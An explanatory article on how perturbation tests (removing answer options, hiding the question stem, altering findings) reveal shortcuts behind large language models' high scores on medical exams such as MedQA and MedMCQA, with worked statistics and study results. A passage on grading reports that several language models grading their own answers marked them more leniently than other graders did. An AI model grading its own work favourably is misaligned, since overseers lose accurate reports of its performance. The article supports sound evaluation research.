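# Shortcuts in AI medical exam scores: tests that change the answer options, the question or the image

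## Medical exam questions and how a perturbation test works

Multiple-choice exams are a standard way to measure the medical ability of large language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Researchers give a model questions written for medical students and doctors, and count how often it picks the answer the examiners marked as correct. On the best-known question set, the strongest models now score above human experts.

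Researchers use perturbation tests to study how models get high exam scores. They deliberately change a question (the perturbation) and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. They have removed or shuffled the answer options, hidden the patient's case and swapped the X-ray. The results give evidence of how much of a high score comes from medical knowledge and how much from the way exams are put together.

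### The parts of a question

An exam question has a stem and a list of options. The stem is everything before the options, usually a short patient case and a question. The option that the examiners count as correct is the key, and the others are distractors. Here is an invented example:

> A 24-year-old man has had pain in the right side of his chest and shortness of breath since this morning. He has no fever or cough. On the right side, breath sounds are absent, and tapping the chest gives an unusually hollow sound. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
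>
> A. Pulmonary embolism
> B. Pneumothorax
> C. Pneumonia
> D. Pleural effusion

The key is B, pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It silences the breath sounds and makes the chest sound hollow when tapped. The closest distractor is pleural effusion, which is fluid in the same space. It also silences the breath sounds but makes the chest sound dull, so the single word "hollow" separates it from the key. Pneumonia, an infection of the lung, usually brings fever and cough. A pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, can cause the same pain and breathlessness but tends to leave the breath sounds and the tapping sound normal.

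### MedQA and MedMCQA

Many of the experiments on text questions draw on two public collections. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, MedQA, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They assembled it from real and mock medical board exams that were publicly available online. It also has Chinese-language parts, but "MedQA" usually means the 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, of which 1,273 form the test set. The question stems average about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most describe a patient. Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one distractor at random from each question, leaving four options. A five-option version is also in use, so scores from different papers do not always refer to the same test.

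*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 four-option questions from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. It excludes duplicates, questions that rely on images or tables, and questions with missing options. The questions are short, averaging under 13 tokens, and most ask for a single fact. The answers to the official test set are not public, so researchers generally score models on the 4,183 validation questions instead.

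*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on a sample of 1,000 MedMCQA questions. Human experts score 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found lower averages across 61 models of many sizes, with 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA.

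OpenAI's o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 with a score of 96.5%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have clustered near the maximum. None of these results includes the strongest models of December 2026, though those models have little room to improve on MedQA.

### Faulty questions and wrong keys

Some of the remaining errors come from defects in the questions. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave the MedQA test set to o1 in January 2025. The model got 63 questions wrong, and they looked up each one on the study platform it came from. Fourteen of these questions had lost a figure needed to answer them. One asks for the cause of a patient's symptoms based on a missing graph of the heart's pumping cycle.

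Another twelve questions were ambiguous, and the platforms had since fixed them. In one, an infant with a heart murmur could have had either a chromosome deletion or effects from alcohol exposure in the womb. The platform later added a muscle spasm that points to the deletion, but MedQA still has the old wording.

Those 26 questions make up 41% of o1's errors, and leaving them out would lift its score from 95% to 97%. The audit covers only questions that o1 got wrong, so it gives no fault rate for the whole set, and o1 may well have happened to match the answer key on other faulty questions. Relabelling every question avoids that bias. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians checked the MedQA test set for missing information, wrong keys and questions with more than one defensible answer.

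Clinicians can often disagree with the answer key on harder questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a set of 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which a January 2024 version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. One group of clinicians agreed with the key on only about 54% of the 319. Clinicians also make mistakes, and choosing questions that a model missed makes faulty questions more likely to be included, so the 54% figure does not apply to MedQA as a whole.

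MedMCQA has no single maintained source to check against. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead looked at the questions that all twelve models in their main comparison got wrong, which were 107 of 3,076 questions from four sets. Of these, 48 came from MedMCQA and only 12 from MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

They then had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer argued for the published answer wherever Opus had objected. Of the objections, 125 stood: 65 among the 107 questions that every model missed, 60 among the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none among the 60 that every model solved. Dropping all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and barely changed the ranking. No clinician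 has judged these objections, and models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, so the 125 are possible errors that still need review.

Some answer keys contain errors. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from a smaller collection, MedExQA, where the key lists the ninth cranial nerve, instead of the fifth, as the one for chewing.

Broken questions, such as those with a wrong answer key or a missing figure, usually lower the score both before and after a perturbation, so they seldom create a false drop. They do make individual answers hard to interpret. A model that disagrees with a wrong answer key may understand the medicine better than one that matches it, and a model that gives the expected answer to a question with a missing figure did so without using the figure.

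### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that leads to the key without the medical knowledge or evidence that the question should test. If the examiners had written option B as a long, careful phrase and the three distractors as single words, a candidate who always picks the longest option would get this question right without knowing anything about lungs. Always picking the second option would also work if examiners tended to put the key there.

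A student can also reach the right answer by ruling out the other options. Suppose the student cannot remember the signs of a pneumothorax but knows that fluid makes the chest sound dull, that pneumonia usually brings a fever, and that a clot tends to leave the breath sounds unchanged. The student can reach B by elimination, and because every step uses medicine and the facts of the case, it would be odd to call this cheating. Ruling out an option because its grammar does not fit the question, however, is a shortcut. Even when elimination relies on medicine, the score measures diagnosis from a list of four candidates, which is easier than diagnosis without a list.

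Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, as Vals AI points out, so a model could in principle answer from memory. This can look just like a shortcut from the outside, but new questions remove only the contamination. If the same kind of examiner writes them in the same way, they will still contain the cues that shortcuts rely on.

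Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for word-for-word memory by giving twelve models the first half of each of 180 questions and asking for the rest. The models completed the question almost verbatim in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and in 4 of 2,160 when it did not. These models therefore seem to recall the exact text rarely, but they could still have retained the link between a case and its answer without the wording.

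*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an invented organ, the Glianorex, to rule out answers from knowledge or memory. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote textbooks about it, and then four-option exam questions based on the textbooks. The tested models had no access to the textbooks, and their training data could not contain the answers. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of the questions, about what guessing yields. The tested models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B (both from 2024), averaged 64%.

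Something in the questions gave the answers away. The result shows that a model can score far above chance on a medical-looking exam with no knowledge of its subject. It is less clear how far this applies to real exams, because language models wrote the questions, and their answer options may contain more clues than those written by an experienced examiner.

A model may answer an exam question correctly by reasoning through the case, recognising the right option among those listed, or remembering the question. All three methods earn the same mark, as Nananukul and Kejriwal note, which makes them hard to tell apart on an ordinary exam. Changing the question can help distinguish them, because a change can stop one method from working while another still works.

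### What each change should do

Before making a change, the experimenter must decide how a competent reader would respond to the new version. Some changes don't affect the medical content, so the answer should stay the same. Others alter the facts, and the answer should change accordingly. Others remove information the reader needs, and the right response is to say that it is missing. The table applies the main perturbations to the chest question. In the two rows about images, a chest X-ray replaces the examination findings.

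| Change to the chest question | Response it should produce |
|---|---|
| Put the options in a new order | Pneumothorax, under its new letter |
| Take the options away | Pneumothorax, in the model's own words |
| Use other wrong diagnoses as distractors, or reword the case without altering its facts | Pneumothorax |
| Replace "pneumothorax" with "none of the other answers" (NOTA) | The NOTA option |
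| Change "hollow" to "dull" | Pleural effusion |
| Swap an X-ray that shows air around the lung for one that shows fluid | Pleural effusion |
| Delete the findings of the chest examination | A statement that the evidence does not settle the matter |
| Withhold the X-ray | A statement that the image is missing |
| Hide the stem and show only the options | A refusal or, if the model has to choose, accuracy near chance level |

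If a model relies on a shortcut, the effect should show up somewhere in the right-hand column. If it favours the letter B, reordering the options will reveal this. If its answer depends on the general picture of a young man with chest pain and not on the findings, it will still answer "pneumothorax" when the chest sounds dull. In that case the sign of a shortcut is an unchanged answer, which an experimenter who watched only for falling scores could miss.

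The rows about missing evidence need more care. *Green Shielding* (2026) gives an example based on a real MedQA case, a 66-year-old man with months of fatigue. The original includes his blood counts and a blood smear with needle-shaped structures inside immature cells, which strongly suggest a leukaemia. The altered version drops the vital signs and test results. The remaining details are his fatigue, a list of medicines and a large spleen, which fit many conditions.

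An exam that accepts only a letter as an answer gives the model no way to say this. A doctor forced to choose would probably also do better than chance, because some diseases are more common than others in men of that age. Accuracy above chance on a stripped question is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, but the evidence gets stronger as that accuracy approaches the accuracy on the full question.

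The 26 faulty MedQA questions that Liu and colleagues found are an accidental test of the same kind, since each lacked a figure or detail needed to answer it. Neither o1 nor o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, pointed out a problem in any of them. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, pointed out five missing figures and one ambiguity, but answered the other 20 questions without mentioning a problem. This suggests that newer models are somewhat more likely to point out faults, though the sample is small and consists entirely of questions that o1 had already got wrong.

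A standing objection to all of these tests is that the changed question may simply be harder. Naming a disease without a list of options is harder than picking it from one, for people as well as models, and a clumsy edit can leave a question with two good answers or none. A fall in accuracy shows that the change mattered, but determining whether it mattered because it removed a shortcut requires looking at the details of the change and at how people cope with it.

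### Counting the difference

The simplest measure compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on the changed versions. The difference is best given in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points, or a relative fall of 25%, since the model has lost a quarter of its correct answers. A fall from 40% to 20% is also 20 points, but the relative fall is 50%. Press reports and abstracts may give either figure, and a reader who confuses them can easily mistake a modest effect for a large one.

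Either number should be compared with chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing: 25% with four options and 20% with five. On a four-option test, a drop from 45% to 25% leaves a model no better than guessing, while an equal drop from 95% to 75% leaves it well above chance. Removing an option raises chance level. With one distractor removed from the chest question, for example, it rises from 25% to about 33%.

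A strategy that ignores the questions can beat chance when the correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, counted how often each letter was correct in the 2,816 MedMCQA validation questions marked as having a single answer. A was correct in 33.7% of them and D in only 18.3%. Always answering A would score 33.7%, almost nine points above the 25% expected by chance. One of the two small models in that study, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, scored 36.9%, which suggests some medical knowledge when compared with chance but very little when compared with always answering A.

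Next comes the question of whether a difference could be luck. Because the model answers the same questions twice, the experimenter can pair the results question by question. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 74 right after a change:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 2 | 18 |

The McNemar test, the usual tool for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the ten questions that switched, because the 72 that stayed right and the 18 that stayed wrong give no information about the direction of the effect. If the change made no real difference, each of the ten was equally likely to switch either way, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often ten such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2.

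Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 56 have two heads or fewer (1 with none, 10 with one and 45 with two), and another 56 have two tails or fewer. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 112 divided by 1,024, or about 0.11. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a net fall of 6 points on 100 questions is not enough to rule out luck.

The p-value for a 6-point fall depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If six questions had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, p would be about 0.03. If 28 had gone one way and 22 the other, it would be about 0.48. On an exam of 1,000 questions, 80 lost and 20 gained would also give a net fall of 6 points, but p would be far below 0.001. A paper that reports only the two accuracies therefore leaves out counts the reader needs, and a small study that finds "no significant effect" may just have had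 too few questions to detect one.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used the test to compare a majority vote of twelve models, which scored 88.0% over all four question sets, with the best single model, which scored 88.3%. The p-value was 0.47, so the difference was not statistically significant. Experimenters who try many models and many changes also have to allow for the number of tests, since about one test in twenty will give a p-value below 0.05 even when there is no real difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal corrected their p-values for this, as did Liu and colleagues.

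### Why the unchanged exam needs repeating

Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Most produce text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely words. Warner and colleagues ran their models at the developers' recommended settings. Nananukul and Kejriwal, like Liu and colleagues, set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness but not always all of it. Companies also update the models behind their online services without notice, so tests run in March and May may not use quite the same system.

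Some answers will therefore switch even if the experimenter changes nothing. If the model answered the same 100 unaltered questions a second time, five answers might go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. That makes ten switched answers, as many as in the example above. A researcher who reported that a perturbation "changed 10% of the answers" would then be describing only the model's random variation. Counting switched answers gives no protection against this mistake. The McNemar test gives some, because random switches tend to cancel out in the net score.

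The problem gets worse when a study keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time. This selection is reasonable, because only a correct answer can become incorrect, but it means that accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. In the example, the model got 80 questions right. If it gets five of those wrong when it answers the same questions again unchanged, accuracy on the selected questions drops from 100% to 94%. Researchers who didn't do a repeat run would attribute that six-point drop to the perturbation.

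An experimenter can easily check whether a change in score is larger than the normal variation between runs. They run the original exam and the changed exam several times each, the same number of times and on the same version of the model, then compare the difference in scores between the two exams with the variation among repeats of the same exam.

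## Removing the answer options

When a question lists four options, a model can recognise the right answer, rule out the wrong ones or guess. To test whether it can produce the answer itself, researchers give it the same questions twice, once as printed and once as free-response questions with the options deleted.

### From multiple choice to free response

The chest question from the previous section is easy to convert. The experimenter deletes the four diagnoses and changes "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The case stays the same. A grader then compares the model's reply with the text of the correct option, "pneumothorax", which serves as the reference answer.

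Other questions stop making sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a lower second baby molar, and without a list any true statement about that tooth would be correct. Questions that ask for an exception have the same problem. Riedel, Kaefinger and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's performance in German OB/GYN exams*, quote one that asks which diagnostic measure would not help a pregnant woman with swelling, nausea and disturbed vision, which has countless correct answers without the options. They dropped five negatively worded questions from their free-response test because they could not grade the answers.

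Questions about the next step are harder to spot because they still read well without the answer options. If the chest question asked what to do next, the key might be "chest X-ray", but a doctor could reasonably reply "give oxygen" or "ultrasound of the chest". The examiners only had to make sure the key was the best of the steps they listed.

Experimenters handle these problems in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* used ten US licensing questions that required a diagnosis and excluded any with images or numerical options. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, had a language model rewrite the questions and drop any it classified as impossible to convert. Nananukul and Kejriwal deleted the options from every question in three sets, including the one about the molar. Strict selection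 gives a fairer test but may leave easier questions. Keeping every question makes the two scores directly comparable, but some of the questions are then impossible for anyone to answer.

Removing the options also makes grading harder, because a program can no longer just compare letters. For the chest question, a grader should accept "collapsed lung" as well as "pneumothorax", and reject "a lung problem" as too vague. Two doctors could disagree about whether to accept "tension pneumothorax", a more dangerous form of the condition that this patient shows no sign of.

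Simple text matching cannot make these judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9% on Taveekitworachai and colleagues' free-response questions when its answers had to match the reference word for word, and 49.2% when a language model graded them. Most large experiments therefore use a second model to grade each reply, giving it the question, the reference answer and a set of grading rules.

Some replies are impossible to grade. Several of the smaller DeepSeek reasoning models invented their own answer options for the open-ended questions in *MediQAl*, a set of French exam questions. They then often replied with just a letter from the invented list.

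### How far scores fall

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a question set in which each free-response question has a multiple-choice version. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024 or earlier. On average, the models scored 39.43 points lower without the options. *Scientific Reports* published the study in November 2025 as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*. Singh and colleagues recommend testing both people and machines with free-response questions graded by a language model.

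Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment from September 2026 covers a larger and newer set of models. They ran their fourteen models, from six developers, with and without the options on 2,576 questions. These were their MedQA and MedMCQA questions plus 303 from MedBullets, a set of patient cases written for US exam preparation. They left out their fourth set, PubMedQA, because its answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe", so hiding the options changes little. Claude Sonnet 5 graded all the free-text answers under one fixed set of rules and was given the text of the correct answer but not its letter.

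Across the twelve models in the main averages, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them, a drop of 31.3 points when calculated before rounding. Accuracy fell by 27.1 and 30.1 points for the other two models, which were added to study the effect of model size.

| Question set | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
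| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |

Scores may have fallen further on MedMCQA partly because some of its questions, like the one about the molar, don't make sense without their options. But MedQA and MedBullets consist mostly of full patient cases, and scores on both still fell by more than 28 points.

Every model lost at least 23 points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest without the options, at 65.9%, and lost the fewest points. MedGemma 4B (40.0 points) and MedGemma 27B (37.6), two Google models with extra medical training, lost the most.

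### How much guessing explains

Some of the fall is bound to happen, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still pick the right letter by luck. The two means cover the same twelve models and the same 2,576 questions, all with four options, so the effect of luck is easy to estimate. Suppose that a model knows the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guesses blindly on the remaining 49.1%. It would get a quarter of its guesses right:

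50.9% + (49.1% ÷ 4) = 63.2%

The models actually averaged 82.3%, so blind guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 or so come from recognition, elimination and any other difference between the two tests.

To make up the whole difference, the models would have to pick the correct option on about 64% of the questions they could not answer without options. A candidate who could always rule out two wrong options and then guessed would get only 50% right. Either the models can often rule out all three wrong options, or they recognise the correct one when they see it.

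The same calculation changes the comparison between models:

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points | Expected with guessing | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 74.4% | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 70.5% | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 59.9% | 23.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 61.4% | 24.7 |
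| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 54.1% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 47.6% | 15.2 |

Without the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a score drop almost nine points larger than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Llama knew fewer answers, so it had gained more points by guessing among the options. After correcting for guessing, the drop is about 15 points for each model. The MedGemma models still stand out after this correction.

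### Studies that found smaller falls

In June 2023, Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 191 mock exam questions for *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* (2025). GPT-4 got 168 right (88.0%) with the five answer options and 130 right (68.1%) without them, a fall of 20 points. Random guessing among the five options would explain about 6 of those points.

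GPT-4 got eight questions right without the options and wrong with them, so a plausible distractor can also lead a model away from an answer it would have given unaided. The totals imply that it got another 46 right only when it had the options. By the McNemar test, a split of 46 to 8 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Removing the options lowered accuracy much more on questions about managing a patient than on questions about diagnosis. On 57 diagnosis questions, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 84.2%, a loss of four questions. On 43 management questions, it fell from 86.0% to 51.2%. A case often has one correct diagnosis but several sensible treatments, so part of the larger fall may come from good answers that differ from the answer key.

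Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, repeated the test in December 2024 with the version of GPT-4 then available in ChatGPT. The model scored 93.7% with the options and 81.7% without them, a drop of 12 points compared with 20 in the earlier test. On the management questions, the drop was 14 points compared with 35 earlier.

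The reported p-value for the rise in free-response accuracy, from 130 to 156 correct answers, is 1.00. This must be an error, because a McNemar p-value of 1 requires about as many answers to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With a net gain of 26 out of 191, the p-value could not be much above 0.01. A more serious concern is that ChatGPT could browse the web during the test and the mock papers are public, so some of the improvement might come from looking up the answers.

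In a German study, Riedel and colleagues found no significant fall in ChatGPT's score when they removed the answer options. In February 2023 they gave it patient cases from a university course in obstetrics and gynaecology. It got 39 of 46 right (84.8%) with the options and 33 of 41 (80.5%) without them (p = 0.13).

The first percentage includes five negatively worded questions that the second leaves out. If ChatGPT got all five right, it got 34 of the other 41 right in multiple-choice form, and the true fall was about 2 points. If it got all five wrong, it got 39 of the 41 right, and the fall was nearly 15 points. The test was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Even if five of the 41 answers had gone from right to wrong and none the other way (a 12-point fall), the p-value would have been 0.06. The result is compatible with GPT-4's 7-point fall on the British diagnosis questions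 and does not contradict the larger studies.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that 7 of the 15 models they tested scored at least three points higher in free response than in multiple choice, averaged over four question sets. Several of these models had trouble with the multiple-choice format itself. Qwen2.5 7B scored only 13.4% with the options, but gained almost 18 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that the scoring program could not read the format of many of its original answers.

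The stronger models in that study fell modestly, by 9.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.7 for GPT-4.1 mini. The language model that rewrote the questions could drop awkward ones, so the free-response scores may come from an easier set. The difference from Nananukul and Kejriwal's results suggests that the choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Several acceptable answers

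The correct answer to a multiple-choice exam question is the best of the options listed. Without those options, the model has to give that same answer out of everything a doctor might say, and a grader may mark a reasonable alternative as wrong.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured how often valid answers were marked wrong on MedQA, using a model they had trained to reply with a ranked list of answers. They used the physicians' relabelling from *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, which records additional valid answers for some questions. Of 1,149 lists, 43 (3.7%) had been marked wrong but contained an answer that the physicians accepted. The comparison required nearly identical wording, so it probably missed others. Even so, the figure suggests that valid alternatives explain some, but not most, of the fall in MedQA scores.

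Results from ranked lists also suggest how the options help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could give a list, which averaged 3.4 answers, the list included the key for 68.5% of the questions. When it had to give a single answer, it matched the key on 49.2%. On many questions, it could evidently produce the key but gave a different answer when limited to one. Printed options would help such a model even if it used no clues in their wording, because it could rule out a first choice that was not among them.

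This is partial knowledge rather than a shortcut, but multiple-choice scoring gives it full marks. A doctor seeing a real patient has no list of options to rule out their first idea.

### Errors in grading

The British studies show how much scores can depend on how hedged answers are marked. If a reply contained the correct answer among several alternatives, Casals-Farre and colleagues put it in a middle category, "indeterminate", instead of counting it as correct. Their percentages imply at least 29 such replies in June 2023. Counting those 29 as correct would reduce the fall from 20 points to about 5.

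The follow-up paper lists only 19 indeterminate replies for the same June 2023 test. It also defines the category differently, as a reasonable answer that does not identify the correct option. Both papers still report 130 correct answers. The 20-point fall therefore depends on a grading rule that the two papers describe in incompatible ways.

Doctors do not fully agree with one another either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to grade five models' answers to questions from German medical flashcards. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.612 across pairs of physicians. For most of the questions, no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word,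 so grading was harder than usual.

Philipp and colleagues then had nine language models grade the same answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, close to the 0.709 between a typical physician and the rest of the panel. But four of the five models that graded their own answers graded them more leniently than models from other families did. Most of the models almost never abstained, while physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult.

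Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment avoids the most obvious form of this favouritism because its grader, Claude Sonnet 5, comes from Anthropic, which developed none of the fourteen models graded. In a simple check, the grader also accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the answer key verbatim and rejected all 482 that repeated a distractor.

A hired veterinarian reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts on the less clear-cut answers. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, and called one borderline. In that case, the answer named DNA damage in general, while the answer key specified breaks in both strands. However, the reviewer was not a physician and could see the grader's verdicts and reasons, which makes agreement more likely.

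Finding no wrong rejections in a sample of 25 does not rule them out. If 11% of all rejections were wrong, a sample of that size would have about a one in twenty chance of containing none. Correcting even that many errors would raise the mean free-response score of 50.9% by only five or six points. Grading errors therefore cannot account for most of the 31-point fall, unless the veterinarian made the same mistakes as the grader.

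### Less reasoning in the free-response test

The records of computing cost in Nananukul and Kejriwal's paper point to another possible cause. They give the number of tokens each model used, counting the prompt and the reply together. Dividing by the number of questions shows that some models used far fewer tokens without the options:

| Model | Tokens per question, with options | Tokens per question, without options | Fall in accuracy, in points |
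|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | about 1,800 | about 210 | 40.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | about 1,600 | about 180 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | about 5,700 | about 530 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 1,600 | about 490 | 23.9 |

The three models whose accuracy fell most also had the largest proportional drops in token use, by a factor of roughly nine to eleven. No other model's token use fell by more than a factor of five. The MedGemma models averaged about 200 tokens in the free-response test, including many for the question itself, which left few for written reasoning.

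The comparison is rough because the multiple-choice figures include PubMedQA, whose questions come with long research abstracts, and the prompts may have differed in length. Reasoning may also matter less than the table suggests. Qwen 3.5 9B ran in its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice test, and turning that mode off lowered its score there by only about three points. The drop could be larger without answer options, but the paper doesn't include a free-response run that would test this.

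Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models' scores fell furthest because these models rely more on the options. The token counts could instead explain the larger drop. Medical training also doesn't seem to increase reliance on the options in every model. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that MedGemma 4B and its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 4B, both scored about six points higher in free response than in multiple choice.

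The type of training may matter more than the subject. In the same study, AlphaMed, a medical model trained with rewards for correct multiple-choice answers, fell from 40.5% with answer options to 9.5% without them. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its free-response score to 24.5%. The score of m1, a medical model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, only fell from 39.3% to 39.0%. Both started from the same general model, Qwen2.5 7B.

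### Recall is harder than recognition

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, removing the answer options lowered human scores by 22.29 points and the models' scores by 39.43. A large fall therefore does not prove that a model uses a trick unavailable to students. The 17-point difference is better evidence that those three models depended on the options more than people did, but the models are now at least two years old. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no human group, so their experiment cannot show whether the scores of 2026 models still fall further than people's.

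## Hiding the question and showing only the options

In an options-only test, the experimenter removes the patient description and the question, and the model has to pick from the four answer options alone. If the options contain no clues, it should score about 25%. A higher score means that something in the options, or in the model's memory of them, indicates the correct answer.

### What a list can give away

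Suppose the examiners had written these options for the chest question:

> A. Left-sided pneumothorax
> B. Right-sided pneumothorax, most likely from a burst air pocket in the lung
> C. Right-sided pleural effusion
> D. Asthma

The correct answer is B, and its wording is a clue. Examiners want the correct answer to be beyond dispute, so they may make it longer and more carefully qualified than the wrong options.

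B also overlaps most with the other options: it shares "right-sided" with C and "pneumothorax" with A. No other option contains both terms. Lists like this arise when an examiner writes distractors by changing one part of the correct answer at a time. Educators call this a convergence error, and *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs* (Nguyen, 2026) lists it among the classical flaws of exam questions.

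Asthma is the only option that names no side. A test-taker who drops it and guesses among the rest has a 33% chance of being right. In other lists the odd one out is the correct answer, so this cue helps only if the examiners are consistent about whether the odd one out is right or wrong.

A model may also have seen the question during training and remember that B is the correct answer for this list of options. It would then need no cue in the wording.

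Finally, the model can work out what the question probably was. Three of the four options concern one side of the chest, so the patient in the hidden question probably has abnormal signs on one side. Asthma is an unlikely answer because it affects both lungs. Medical reasoning about a guessed question is harder to call a shortcut than picking the longest option.

Some cues show up only across a whole exam. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a rule that never reads the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training questions. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, a little above the 25% expected from random guessing. Always answering A would score higher, at 33.7% on MedMCQA. Options-only scores should be compared with the scores of rules like these as well as with random guessing.

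### Scores without the stem

Singh and colleagues masked progressively more of each question stem in their FreeMedQA dataset until the whole stem was hidden. With no stem visible, the three models still averaged about 32% on the multiple-choice questions, 6.7 points above chance (p = 0.002). GPT-4o scored highest, at 37.3%, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B averaged only about 29%. Free-response scores fell to nearly zero, as expected when a model sees neither the question nor the answer options.

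GPT-4o's score is what a model would get if it could identify the key from the options on about one question in six and guessed blindly on the others:

16.5% + (83.5% ÷ 4) = 37.4%

The options do give away some information about the answer, but far too little to explain a high exam score on their own. Cues in the options may help a model more when it can also see the question, for example by helping it choose between two diagnoses that both fit the case.

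How well a model can score from the options alone also depends on the subject. *PersianMedQA* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview only the options from a set of Persian medical questions, and the model scored 35.6% overall but 46.8% in medical ethics. Ethics options that mentioned informed consent or patient autonomy tended to be correct, and the model could discard one that proposed withholding information from a patient. Rejecting that option takes some knowledge of ethics, but not the judgement about a particular case that an ethics question is supposed to test.

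### Separating cues from good guesses at the question

An options-only score does not show how the model chose its answers. To investigate this, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice tests, also asks models to guess the missing question. In its shortcut check, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 see only the options. Each model reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the original question, and BenchMarker goes by the majority of the three. Another language model compares the guessed question with the real one.

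BenchMarker flags a shortcut when the models choose the correct option but guess the wrong hidden question. One of its examples lists styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can as the options. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. If it instead infers that the question is about recycling and chooses the can for that reason, BenchMarker would not flag it.

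This distinction matters a lot on some tests. Given only the options, the models solved 83% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. BenchMarker flagged only 6%, because the models had usually guessed the question too. It flagged 31% of HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and 12% of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions that includes several medical subjects. None of the twelve sets it audited is purely medical, so these rates cannot be applied to MedQA or MedMCQA.

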